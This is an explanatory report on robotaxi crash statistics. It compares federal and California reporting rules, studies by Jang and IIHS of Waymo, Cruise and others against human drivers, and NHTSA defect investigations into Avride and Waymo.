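Sandhaus and colleagues propose ways for companies to share safety knowledge without revealing how their systems are designed. Companies could test their cars on a common set of simulated dangerous situations, or let university researchers act as intermediaries for limited datasets. Regulators could define a tier of safety-essential information that companies must share and let them keep the rest private. One interviewee favored federated learning, in which companies train a shared model on their own data without exchanging that data.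 This might make everyone's cars safer, but it wouldn't help an outsider learn why a particular car crashed. The proposals for common tests and mandatory sharing would help the public more.

### More records than human drivers leave

Compulsory reporting can also make an automated fleet look worse than human drivers. In the September 2026 report from Dallas, a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two passengers aboard, and one later said they had sought medical care. Tesla reported it, and the federal data list it as a crash with a fixed object and a minor injury involving hospitalization. If a human driver had hit the same pothole, probably nobody would have called the police, even if the passenger had later seen a doctor.

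The company has little reason to leave a borderline case unreported. The maximum penalty for failing to file is $27,874 per day. If a report takes $500 worth of staff time, then on cost alone the company should file whenever the chance of a single day's maximum fine is above about 2%. A human driver who scrapes a post faces no comparable penalty and may prefer to hide it from the insurer.

Operators of automated fleets also know more about their crashes, so their reports are more complete. Land Line's *Incomplete data clouds impact of hundreds of autonomous vehicle crashes* covers the first federal release, in June 2022. Companies listed the injuries as unknown in only 8 of 130 ADS crashes, compared with three-quarters of nearly 400 Level 2 crashes. More than 100 of the ADS crashes caused no injury, and one caused a serious injury.

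It is less clear that companies file reports they don't owe. The order itself requires many of the reports that might seem unnecessary, because it covers unverified allegations and, before June 2025, covered ADS crashes with any amount of damage. Unnecessary reports also raise a company's crash count, which gives it a reason not to over-report. Since the $1,000 threshold took effect, a company unsure whether a damaged bumper meets it has had to weigh a possible fine against adding a crash to its public record. Two equally honest companies could decide differently, and the one that reports more would look less safe.

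## Why do the sources give different crash counts?

Each source has its own rules about which crashes to include, so the counts would differ even if every company reported promptly and candidly. A few example crashes make the differences easier to see.

### Three crashes traced through the sources

Imagine three crashes in San Francisco, each involving a Waymo robotaxi that is driving itself with nobody at the wheel:

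- A van rolls into a robotaxi that has stopped at a red light and does $400 of damage.
- A robotaxi scrapes a parked car while pulling over and does $600 of damage.
- A car runs a red light and hits the side of a robotaxi. An airbag inflates in the car, and its driver bruises a wrist but doesn't go to hospital.

| Source and period | $400 bump | Parked-car scrape | Side impact with airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
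| Federal reports, May 2023 to June 15, 2025 | Monthly report | Monthly report | Five-day report |
| Federal reports since June 16, 2025 | No report | Monthly report | Five-day report |
| California registry until April 27, 2026, test vehicle | OL 316 | OL 316 | OL 316 |
| California registry until April 27, 2026, deployed vehicle | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| California registry since April 28, 2026, either kind | No report | Report | Report |
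| Waymo's injury and airbag totals | Not counted | Not counted | Counted in both |
| State police database | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

In spring 2025, the three crashes would have led to three mandatory federal reports and no mandatory state reports if they involved a robotaxi in commercial service. By summer 2026, they would have led to two federal reports and two state reports. The fleet's record might therefore seem to have improved to an analyst with only the federal file and worsened to one with only the state file. Waymo's injury and airbag totals would have included one of the three crashes in either year.

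A minor bump may still be reportable today if it breaks one of the robotaxi's sensors. Robotaxis carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a tap that would barely mark an ordinary car can cost more than $1,000 to repair. Two fleets with identical bumps could therefore file different numbers of reports if one mounts its sensors nearer the bumper.

The police database is the hardest to predict. Someone would probably call the police after the side impact. The owner of the parked car might also call them, but a report of property damage alone might never reach the state.

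### From 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes

The federal file often contains several reports of the same crash, contrary to the table's assumption of one report per crash from each source. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) combined all the ADS reports that companies filed under the federal order for crashes up to August 2026 into a list of separate crashes.

| Step | Rows removed | Rows left |
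|---|---|---|
| All ADS filings | | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 437 | 3,336 |
| Remove reports that don't confirm the automation was engaged | 83 | 3,253 |
| Remove crashes in parking lots | 222 | 3,031 |
| Merge reports of the same crash | 363 | 2,668 |
| Remove crashes that the narrative shows to be out of scope | 218 | 2,450 |

Counting rows would overstate the number of in-scope crashes by 54%. Most of the excess rows (800) are updates or second reports of the same crash.

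Earlier versions of an updated report are simple to remove. NHTSA gives every report an ID that stays the same when the company updates the report, and it numbers each version. An analyst only has to keep the highest-numbered version for each ID.

Some crashes have more than one report mainly because NHTSA required repeat filings until June 2025. If a Cruise robotaxi had put a cyclist in hospital in June 2023, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, would each have had to file a report within a day and another on the tenth day, producing at least four rows in NHTSA's data. Under the current order, the same crash could produce just one row, so the number of rows would have fallen after June 2025 even without the new damage threshold.

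NHTSA's "Same Incident ID" is meant to link such reports. Jang found that it had already joined 149 groups of reports from Cruise and General Motors, and 139 groups from Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that handles Waymo's test drivers. Only five more pairs needed merging by hand, and their narratives cited each other's report numbers. The ID evidently works much better than some researchers believed, as they thought it linked only reports from the same company. A duplicate with neither a matching ID nor a cited report number could still be in the list.

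A single report can also cover two automated vehicles. Waymo's downloadable crash file lists one report in two rows because the crash involved two Waymo cars, one of them legally parked. A crash count should include that event once, but a vehicle count would include it twice unless it excludes parked cars, as Waymo's comparison does.

The last 218 removals relied on the companies' written narratives. According to these, the automation was off at the moment of impact in 174 cases, no collision had occurred in 38, and the crash was on private property in 11. (Five cases fell into two of these categories.) A collision could be ruled out if the suspected contact turned out to be a pothole, so the Dallas pothole report from September 2026 would probably be removed too.

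Careful researchers can disagree about these exclusions. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives themselves and counted 736 crashes for 2021 to 2024, while Jang counted 828. Part of the difference probably comes from how each treated doubtful events. The institute's researchers judged that 76 of 977 incidents weren't crashes, while Jang removed an event only if the narrative clearly ruled it out. But the institute's researchers kept crashes in which a test driver took over at the last moment to avoid a collision. Jang's instructions would exclude those crashes because they require the automation to be on at impact.

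### A filter that selects one company

Many studies need only the crashes that happened in driverless operation. The federal form has a field for the type of driver or operator, where Waymo enters "None" for its driverless cars but Cruise always entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" therefore leaves out Cruise's driverless crashes.

Among the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, selecting "None" gives 456, and 455 of those are Waymo's. A study of driverless cars that used this filter would cover almost only Waymo's crashes. It would omit the Cruise crash of October 2023, the best-known driverless crash of the period. Adding the remote-operator value raises the total to 576 and lowers Waymo's share to 79%.

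The wider definition can include cars that arguably have a human driver, because the form doesn't distinguish a remote employee who steers the car from one who only gives it advice. Jang therefore runs every comparison under both definitions. This is sensible, but the results depend mostly on Waymo under either definition.

### Tow trucks and crash severity

Towing is a poor measure of crash severity for robotaxis, even though it usually suggests serious damage and is enough to require a five-day federal report for an ADS vehicle. Tow trucks took away only the automated vehicle in 791 of the 2,450 crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159.

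Jang argues that damage can't explain this, because the automated vehicle is usually stationary when another vehicle hits it and should need fewer tows, not more. The stationary vehicle may not always have less damage, but a five-to-one ratio is hard to explain by damage. The more likely reason is how the companies run their fleets. If a light knock puts a sensor out of alignment, the robotaxi can't drive itself away and has no driver to take it home, whereas a human driver would drive away with the same dent.

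Including tows of automated vehicles greatly increases severity counts. Jang set a minimum severity threshold, which a crash met if it involved a tow, an airbag deployment or an injury that police would grade as at least a suspected minor one. Of the 2,450 crashes, 1,052 met the threshold, but only 384 did when Jang ignored tows of the automated vehicle alone. Nearly two-thirds of the 1,052 crashes had therefore qualified only because a company had its own vehicle towed.

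The choice of which tows to count can produce spurious findings. Backing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of automated-vehicle crashes as of human-driven ones when every tow was counted, but none remained when only the other party's tows were counted. For sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the ratio fell from 2.2 to 0.34, so they went from a larger share of automated-vehicle crashes than of human-driven ones to a smaller share.

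The same problem affects trends within a fleet. If an operator started sending a technician to realign sensors at the roadside, it would file fewer five-day reports even if its crashes did not change.

### Empty cars and injuries

Empty cars also distort comparisons of injuries, but the federal form has no field for the number of people aboard. Jang identified empty cars from the question about whether all passengers wore seat belts, which includes "No Passenger In Vehicle" as an option. Companies answered this question for 99.8% of crashes. The car was empty in 52.1% of driverless crashes, compared with 2.9% of those with a human supervisor.

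| Group | Crashes | Share with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles, all | 167 | 28.1% |
| Automated vehicles, empty | 87 | 13.8% |
| Automated vehicles, occupied | 80 | 43.8% |
| Human-driven vehicles | 103,096 | 65.6% |

The gap between human-driven vehicles and all automated ones is 37.5 percentage points. Counting only occupied automated vehicles narrows the gap to 21.8 points, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the original gap.

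That figure is rough because, with only 80 crashes of occupied vehicles, chance alone could move their injury share by about 11 percentage points either way. Removing the empty cars corrects one distortion but may introduce another, because the occupied cars were mostly on paid trips, which may differ in route, time and speed from the trips a car makes to reach its next passenger.

Jang's 42% estimate concerns how often a crash hurts someone once it has happened. Waymo's claimed 82% reduction in injury crashes is measured per mile and also depends on how often its cars crash, so the 42% can't be subtracted from it. Jang's estimate still supports the safety advocates who objected that empty cars make the fleet's injury record look better.

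### Comparing crash mix without mileage

Jang also asks whether automated vehicles have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers, a question that can be answered without mileage data.

Comparing the mix of crash types can show where a fleet's weaknesses differ from those of human drivers, but not which of them is safer. Suppose turning crashes make up 5% of a fleet's crashes and 10% of human drivers' crashes. If the fleet crashes twice as often per mile overall, it has as many turning crashes per mile as human drivers do, despite the smaller share.

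The human crashes come from the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), NHTSA's national sample of crashes that police recorded. To match them, Jang had to remove minor bumps from the federal reports on automated vehicles. One method set a minimum severity, with tows counted in three ways. The other used a language model to assess whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, with "maybe" answers either included or left out. In a further version, Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive. Combined with two definitions of driverless operation, these versions gave twelve comparisons for each crash type.

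Only two differences held in all twelve. Driverless vehicles had a smaller share of turn-across-path crashes, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, and a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole or leaving the road. Under the wider definition of driverless operation, their share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share for turn-across-path crashes and 0.19 to 0.56 times for single-vehicle crashes. Both ratios were lower under the "None" definition, which is almost entirely Waymo.

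The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. The federal form records what the vehicle hit, so Jang could check the language model's classifications against 59 known cases. The model identified all 59 but also wrongly included some other crashes. Correcting for that widened the gap with human drivers.

The turn-across-path result depends more on the model, because the form doesn't record which way the vehicles were heading. The difference would disappear only if the model missed more than half of these crashes, which seems unlikely. Jang also counted every crash with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was making a left turn or a U-turn. This must overcount turn-across-path crashes, yet the ratio stayed between 0.57 and 0.76 in the comparisons without reweighting. It rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human crashes, so the form data alone aren't enough to confirm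 the result under every method.

Waymo's own mileage-based research supports both findings because it found large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding seems to contradict the turning result. It matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones, and found that the automated group was about twice as likely to crash when turning. But it included human-supervised systems, covered all turns, and estimated the odds of a crash under matched conditions rather than how crashes divide by type. Jang doesn't try to reconcile the two studies case by case, so the disagreement remains partly unexplained.

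### Who hits whom from behind

Rear-end crashes allow a further comparison without mileage, using a method called quasi-induced exposure. Researchers often assume that the number of times a group of vehicles is struck reflects how much it drives, because drivers who aren't at fault are more or less a random sample of the traffic. The ratio of the times the group strikes another vehicle to the times it is struck then measures how prone it is to hit others.

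For human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles in rear-end crashes is 1, since each crash between them adds one vehicle to each count. For driverless vehicles, Jang estimates a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. Without Waymo, the estimate is similar, at 0.143, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. Other companies' vehicles also seem to strike less often than they are struck, but the estimate is too imprecise to show by how much.

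The assumption fails if automated vehicles are hit from behind more often because they brake abruptly. If a fleet strikes 12 vehicles and would have been hit from behind 50 times had it driven smoothly, its ratio should be 12/50, or 0.24. If sudden braking doubles the rear impacts to 100, the ratio falls to 0.12, and the fleet gets a better score even though it drove worse.

Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking by checking how often vehicles were stationary when they were rear-ended. The figure was 52% for automated vehicles and 65% for human-driven ones. This is only weak evidence against abrupt braking, because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when the one behind hits it. Crash rates per mile are a better test. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, although the margin of error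 just includes no difference. For Waymo, at least, abrupt braking is unlikely to explain such a low ratio.

In several other kinds of crash, automated vehicles were stationary far more often than human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, for example, 65% of automated vehicles had stopped, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles in the same position. A stationary robotaxi hasn't driven into anyone, but it may have been blocking a lane, and the figures don't distinguish that from waiting to proceed.

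### Company wording and machine coding

Jang used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the narratives into categories such as crash type and injury severity. Jang instructed the model to ignore fault and use only the points of contact to identify which vehicle had struck the other. Jang then compared the model's output with the contact areas that companies had entered elsewhere on the form.

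The form listed the automated vehicle as the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them. Relying on the model would have cut the share of crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other party from 10.7% to 4.1%. Jang attributes the difference to the model following the companies' accounts, which tend to describe the other party as doing the hitting. This is plausible, but Jang didn't test it by giving the model neutral rewrites of the same accounts, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary error.

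For this reason, the rear-end ratio of 0.121 uses the form's contact data instead of the model's answers. Companies fill in the contact data too, but a box for "front" or "rear" gives them less room to choose what to emphasize than a paragraph does. The result is also a reason to distrust another language model's judgments of responsibility, based on California's OL 316 forms.

Narratives also omit facts that the company recorded elsewhere on the form. Of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the model classed 20 as too minor for a police report, and none of those 20 narratives mentioned the airbag. Of 512 crashes for which the form listed a police agency, the model put 237 in the same category because the narrative didn't mention the police. A count of police-reportable crashes based only on the narratives will therefore be too low.

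The model matched the form in over 95% of checkable cases for injury severity, tows and airbags, but in only 74% for crash type. Jang also made controlled changes to 50 narratives to test the model's ratings of police-reportability. Adding an injury or another clear reason to call the police raised the rating at least 94% of the time. But changes that should have made no difference altered the rating in about 18% of cases. Even renaming the operator altered it in 14%, which is a concern because Jang gave the model the company's name with every narrative and could easily have left it out.

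Jang had no set of crashes hand-coded for the study. The model rated 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable in a sample chosen to match Teoh and colleagues' sample, for which they arrived at 21.6%. Those percentages are fairly close, but they don't show that the model and the human readers chose the same crashes.

The paper is a single-author preprint, so no co-author or journal referee has checked its many decisions about merging and excluding reports. Other researchers can repeat the work because the crash data are public and Jang printed the full instructions given to the model. The findings on duplicates, operator codes and tows are the easiest to check because they rely mainly on the form's fields. The crash-mix results need more caution and may already be out of date. CRSS data end in 2024, so the comparison leaves out 1,622 of the 2,450 crashes, including all those with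 the newest software.

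## Which fleets and places can be compared with human drivers?

Jang could include every company that files federal reports because comparing types of crash doesn't require mileage data. Comparing crash rates requires mileage data, and Waymo is the only driverless operator that publishes enough of it. In the most thorough outside comparison, a July 2026 study, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024.

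### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The three authors began with the federal ADS reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Federal records | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Usable crashes | 736 |
| Possibly police-reportable crashes | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo in driverless operation | 64 |

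The first step removed updates and duplicate filings. The second removed 239 incidents because the automation was off (107), the location was not a public road (88) or the authors did not consider the event a crash (76), such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. Some incidents were excluded for more than one reason. Another two had narratives too incomplete to judge.

The authors then read the remaining narratives and sorted them by hand. They accepted a classification if two of the three agreed on it, and all three discussed the rest.

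### The reasonable-person test

To make the companies' reports comparable with police data, the authors asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Waymo instead adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total.

The authors used judgment, not a formula, to decide whether each crash was reportable. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Otherwise they weighed the force of the impact, the damage, the injuries and the likely reason for any tow. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, and counted every "maybe" as reportable, which works against Waymo.

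The result therefore depends a good deal on judgment. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes counted as reportable, 39 were "maybe" cases, and counting only the other 25 would raise the reduction from 68% to 88%. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which would mean that 139 of the 308 driverless crashes marked "no" were misclassified. That many errors seems unlikely, even with narratives as vague as "sustained minor damage".

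As a check, the authors looked at whether the federal form mentioned police involvement. It did for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. The steady decline suggests they applied the test consistently. But the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, and adding the other two groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. These figures don't support their inference that the count is conservative, meaning too high if anything.

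Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, or 1.66 per million miles, which is 59% below the human rate. This estimate is rough because the percentages describe all the fleets together, and police may get involved in minor robotaxi crashes that they would ignore if the cars were ordinary ones. Still, it suggests that 68% could be somewhat too high.

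### The overall result

Waymo's vehicles had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which corresponds to a reduction of 60% to 75%. The interval accounts for chance but not for errors of judgment in reading the narratives.

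Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. This difference in how miles are split between cities has very little effect on the comparison. Multiplying Waymo's mileage in each city by the human crash rate there gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's actual total of 64 is 67% lower.

Some kinds of crash are too rare for a useful comparison. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.38 to 3.7 times. They had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

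According to the study, a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a fleet "safe". The study also describes its result as applying to Waymo's current technology, but its newest crash data are from December 2024, so "current" already somewhat overstated how recent the evidence was when the study appeared.

### Why the study rates only Waymo

The 159 possibly reportable crashes include 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. No crash rate could be calculated for these companies, because the federal order collects no mileage and they had published little or none.

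Researchers have compared Cruise with human drivers in one city, San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars there with human Uber drivers, leaving out freeways. It used mileage that companies had reported to California regulators, including the Public Utilities Commission. Between March 2022 and August 2023, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often.

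Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to settle whether either fleet was safer than human drivers. Their Uber figures also came from 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic, and the robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts. But those problems affected both robotaxi fleets, so they don't readily explain why Waymo's and Cruise's rates were on opposite sides of the human rate.

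### Why pooling fleets misleads

An average for "driverless cars" in San Francisco in 2023 would have hidden that difference. The possibly reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study show that pooling crash types also hides differences.

| Share of driverless crashes | Cruise (41) | Waymo (64) | Pooled (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In San Francisco | 78% | 39% | 54% |
| In 2023 | 93% | 25% | 51% |
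| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% | 64% |
| Front-to-rear | 17% | 30% | 25% |
| T-bone | 29% | 17% | 22% |
| Backing | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| Automated car was or may have been the main contributor | 22% | 16% | 18% |

The pooled column doesn't describe either company or explain why they differ. Cruise drove mostly on slow San Francisco streets, so its larger share of T-bone crashes may come from the junctions there rather than from its software. With so few crashes, the difference could also be due to chance.

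Pooling Waymo and Cruise distorts trends most, because Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023. Their combined count of possibly reportable driverless crashes fell from 54 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but only because Cruise had stopped. Waymo's own count rose from 16 to 47. Its mileage more than quadrupled, so its crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

### Results by city

The study's figures differ widely from city to city. The last column of this table gives the 95% range for chance variation, calculated from the number of Waymo crashes with the human rate held fixed.

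| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

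The Austin result says almost nothing about safety. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.9 crashes there, and they had two. One crash fewer would have made the result 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher. (IIHS gave the figure as 4% higher in its news release, apparently because of rounding.)

Those two crashes are consistent with very different levels of safety. If Waymo's true crash rate in Austin were 68% below the human rate, two or more crashes would still occur about one time in eight. If it were double the human rate, two or fewer would occur about one time in four. Waymo would have needed to drive roughly 3 million miles in Austin to distinguish a 68% reduction from chance. It has since driven far more than that, and its own figures show a large reduction in injury crashes there.

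### Damage thresholds and the San Francisco gap

Waymo seems to do much better in Phoenix than in San Francisco, and chance doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the human data. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the differences between cities may reflect inconsistencies in police reportability.

During the study, Arizona's threshold for reporting property damage to police was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. A human driver's crash that did $600 of damage could therefore appear in the police data in Phoenix but would fall below the threshold in Los Angeles. The authors did not adjust for this difference, though they ran a sensitivity analysis. If they applied the same standard to Waymo's crashes in every city, Arizona's lower threshold would have raised only the human crash rate in Phoenix, making Waymo look better there.

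San Francisco's data on human drivers may be missing many crashes that only damaged property. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in its data, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. San Francisco's crashes could instead be unusually harmful, but missing reports are quite possible because California police agencies don't have to send the state their reports of crashes that only damaged property.

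The gap between cities nearly disappears when the comparison uses only injury crashes, which don't depend on a damage threshold. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate in Phoenix, 77% below in Los Angeles and 76% below in San Francisco. These percentages are based on seven, two and five Waymo crashes, respectively. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 cars were also empty, which lowers its injury rate in every city. Even so, the percentages give little reason to think Waymo's advantage is much smaller in San Francisco.

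The comparison is also difficult because Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco itself, while the human figures cover the whole urbanized area, including Oakland. Across the four cities, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as reasonable and simple to define. The location-adjusted human injury rate on Waymo's hub is several times higher for San Francisco, even without correcting for unreported crashes.

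Official mileage estimates also add some noise to the comparison. The estimate for San Francisco's human drivers rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, while Phoenix's fell from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion. The authors suspect an error or a change in state reporting. If San Francisco's mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's reduction there would have been 41% instead of 35%.

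### Leaving out freeways

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, so the human data excludes freeway crashes and miles. Freeways accounted for 22% of the human drivers' crashes. Including them would have lowered the human crash rate and made Waymo look worse.

Some police records didn't give the type of road, so the study identified likely freeways by name. If it mistook an ordinary street for a freeway, it left that street's crashes out of the human crash rate but still counted its miles, which made human drivers look slightly safer than they were.

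The study's result therefore applies to surface streets. Waymo began offering some riders freeway routes in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The study period had ended almost a year earlier.

### Where Waymo publishes its mileage

Waymo now publishes far more mileage than Teoh and colleagues had, but only for five metropolitan areas.

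| Area | Driverless miles in the IIHS study (millions) | Driverless miles through June 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 16.0 | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 67.1 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | None | 8.6 |
| Total | 50.0 | 271.3 |

More than four-fifths of the published miles came after the study period, and only Waymo has made a comparison with human drivers that covers all the published miles. Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of those miles, so a national figure for Waymo mostly reflects its driving in those three places.

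The hub gives no mileage for nine of the 14 areas Waymo serves. Quartz (2026) listed 11 areas in July 2026, including Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Nashville and Orlando. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to the public in September, bringing the total to 14. Some of the nine are no longer small trials. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa had together served hundreds of thousands of riders.

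The areas also keep changing. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that in late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Crash rates for "Los Angeles" in 2024 and 2027 will therefore describe different sets of streets. An analyst comparing them needs mileage by neighborhood, which Waymo publishes for the areas on its hub.

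### What the results can't be extended to

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new Waymo cities or to other companies. The 68% reduction may not hold in Nashville, for example. Waymo's crash rate could change on unfamiliar roads, and the local human rate may be higher or lower. Even if Waymo's cars had crashed at the same rate everywhere, 1.28 per million miles, the reduction would have been 72% in Phoenix and 47% in San Francisco because human crash rates differ between the two cities.

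In a city with a human crash rate like Austin's, only a few million driverless miles are enough to detect a large difference from human drivers in police-reportable crashes, provided someone publishes the mileage. San Diego may be the first of the new cities to have an estimate, if the California DMV publishes its new quarterly mileage reports.

It is still unclear how even Waymo compares with human drivers on freeways, because the company's own comparison also leaves freeways out. A fleet's good performance at junctions is little evidence of how well it merges at 65 mph, and mistakes do more harm at freeway speeds.

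None of the evidence covers driving in snow. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its analysis, which supply both its own record and the human benchmark, get no appreciable snowfall. In the IIHS study, 62 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on dry roads and the other two on wet ones. The cars will encounter winter conditions in Denver, but the public can't calculate a crash rate there until Waymo publishes the mileage.

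The study's results don't apply to automated trucks either, because every driverless Waymo in it was a passenger vehicle. A loaded truck takes longer to stop and can do more damage in a crash.

Other robotaxi companies may be as safe as Waymo, or much less safe. They use different software, sensors and operating rules, and San Francisco's experience with Cruise is a good reason not to assume that one company's record predicts another's.

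## Can crash reports reveal a fault shared by a whole fleet?

One car's mistake can be a very good guide to how the rest of its fleet will behave, though one company's crash record is a poor guide to another's. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. Minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. The recall that followed, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, covered all the driverless software that Waymo had released before December 20, 2023, because every car running it could have made the same mistake.

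A software update can remove a fault from every car within weeks, but it can also spread one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), for example, concerns a change in how Waymo's whole fleet behaved around stopped school buses. NHTSA cites over-the-air updates as a reason for collecting reports of less serious crashes monthly instead of quarterly. It hopes the reports will show "systematic problems with specific vehicles or systems".

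### The Avride investigation

Avride develops automated driving software and carries Uber passengers in Dallas, with an operator in the driver's seat. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of its cars, the first stage of a defect investigation, numbered PE26003. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the opening summary from the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, names SGO crash reports as what prompted the case. It covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin by a fleet of about 200 cars. One crash led to an alleged minor injury and the others only damaged property. (The summary lists 18 reports, but three are versions of the same one.)

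Most of these crashes would have attracted little attention on their own. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a web copy of one filing, describes an Avride car in Dallas changing lanes at 7 mph and hitting the side of a heavy truck. Only the Avride car was damaged. But other Avride cars had also moved into occupied lanes, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, or hit objects sticking out into their lane. NHTSA suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

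The federal damage threshold exempts only minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the autonomous one, so it doesn't exclude crashes caused by a fault that makes autonomous vehicles drive into things.

NHTSA needed more than the crash reports. Its staff watched video of every crash before opening the case, and in June the agency sent Avride a formal request for information. Avride then reviewed the crashes together with its disengagement data and near-miss records, which are not in the federal file. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed on August 19, Avride conceded that its software could steer a car into the next lane without yielding or leaving enough room. The operator might have too little warning to prevent a collision. The recall covered 223 vehicles.

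Avride had fixed most of the problem before the federal investigation. It released three software updates between January 5 and March 26, and the last had reached every car by April 27, nine days before the investigation opened. The investigation did lead to a formal recall and a public description of the fault, and in July Avride added another update that warns the operator of a possible collision.

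The case is still a success for crash reporting, because NHTSA found a shared fault in a small fleet without knowing how many miles the cars had driven. But the recall covers only the sideways movements, not failing to slow for a stopped vehicle or hitting a stationary object, which NHTSA had also seen in the videos. Avride's account refers to 21 incidents instead of 16, probably because NHTSA had added some by the time of its June request.

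### Waymo's collisions with gates and chains

NHTSA opened an earlier investigation, PE24016, on May 13, 2024, drawing on a wider mix of sources. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 22 incidents involving Waymo cars. Seventeen were crashes, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and all 17 came from SGO reports. The other five involved no crash, and NHTSA found them in public sources.

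Ten days later, NHTSA sent Waymo a longer list in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). The additions included a May 21 crash with a utility pole in Phoenix. NHTSA knew about that crash from a YouTube video and did not yet have an SGO report number for it.

| NHTSA's list | Crashes from SGO reports | Crashes from elsewhere | Incidents without a crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | 17 | 0 | 5 | 22 |
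| May 23, 2024 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 31 |

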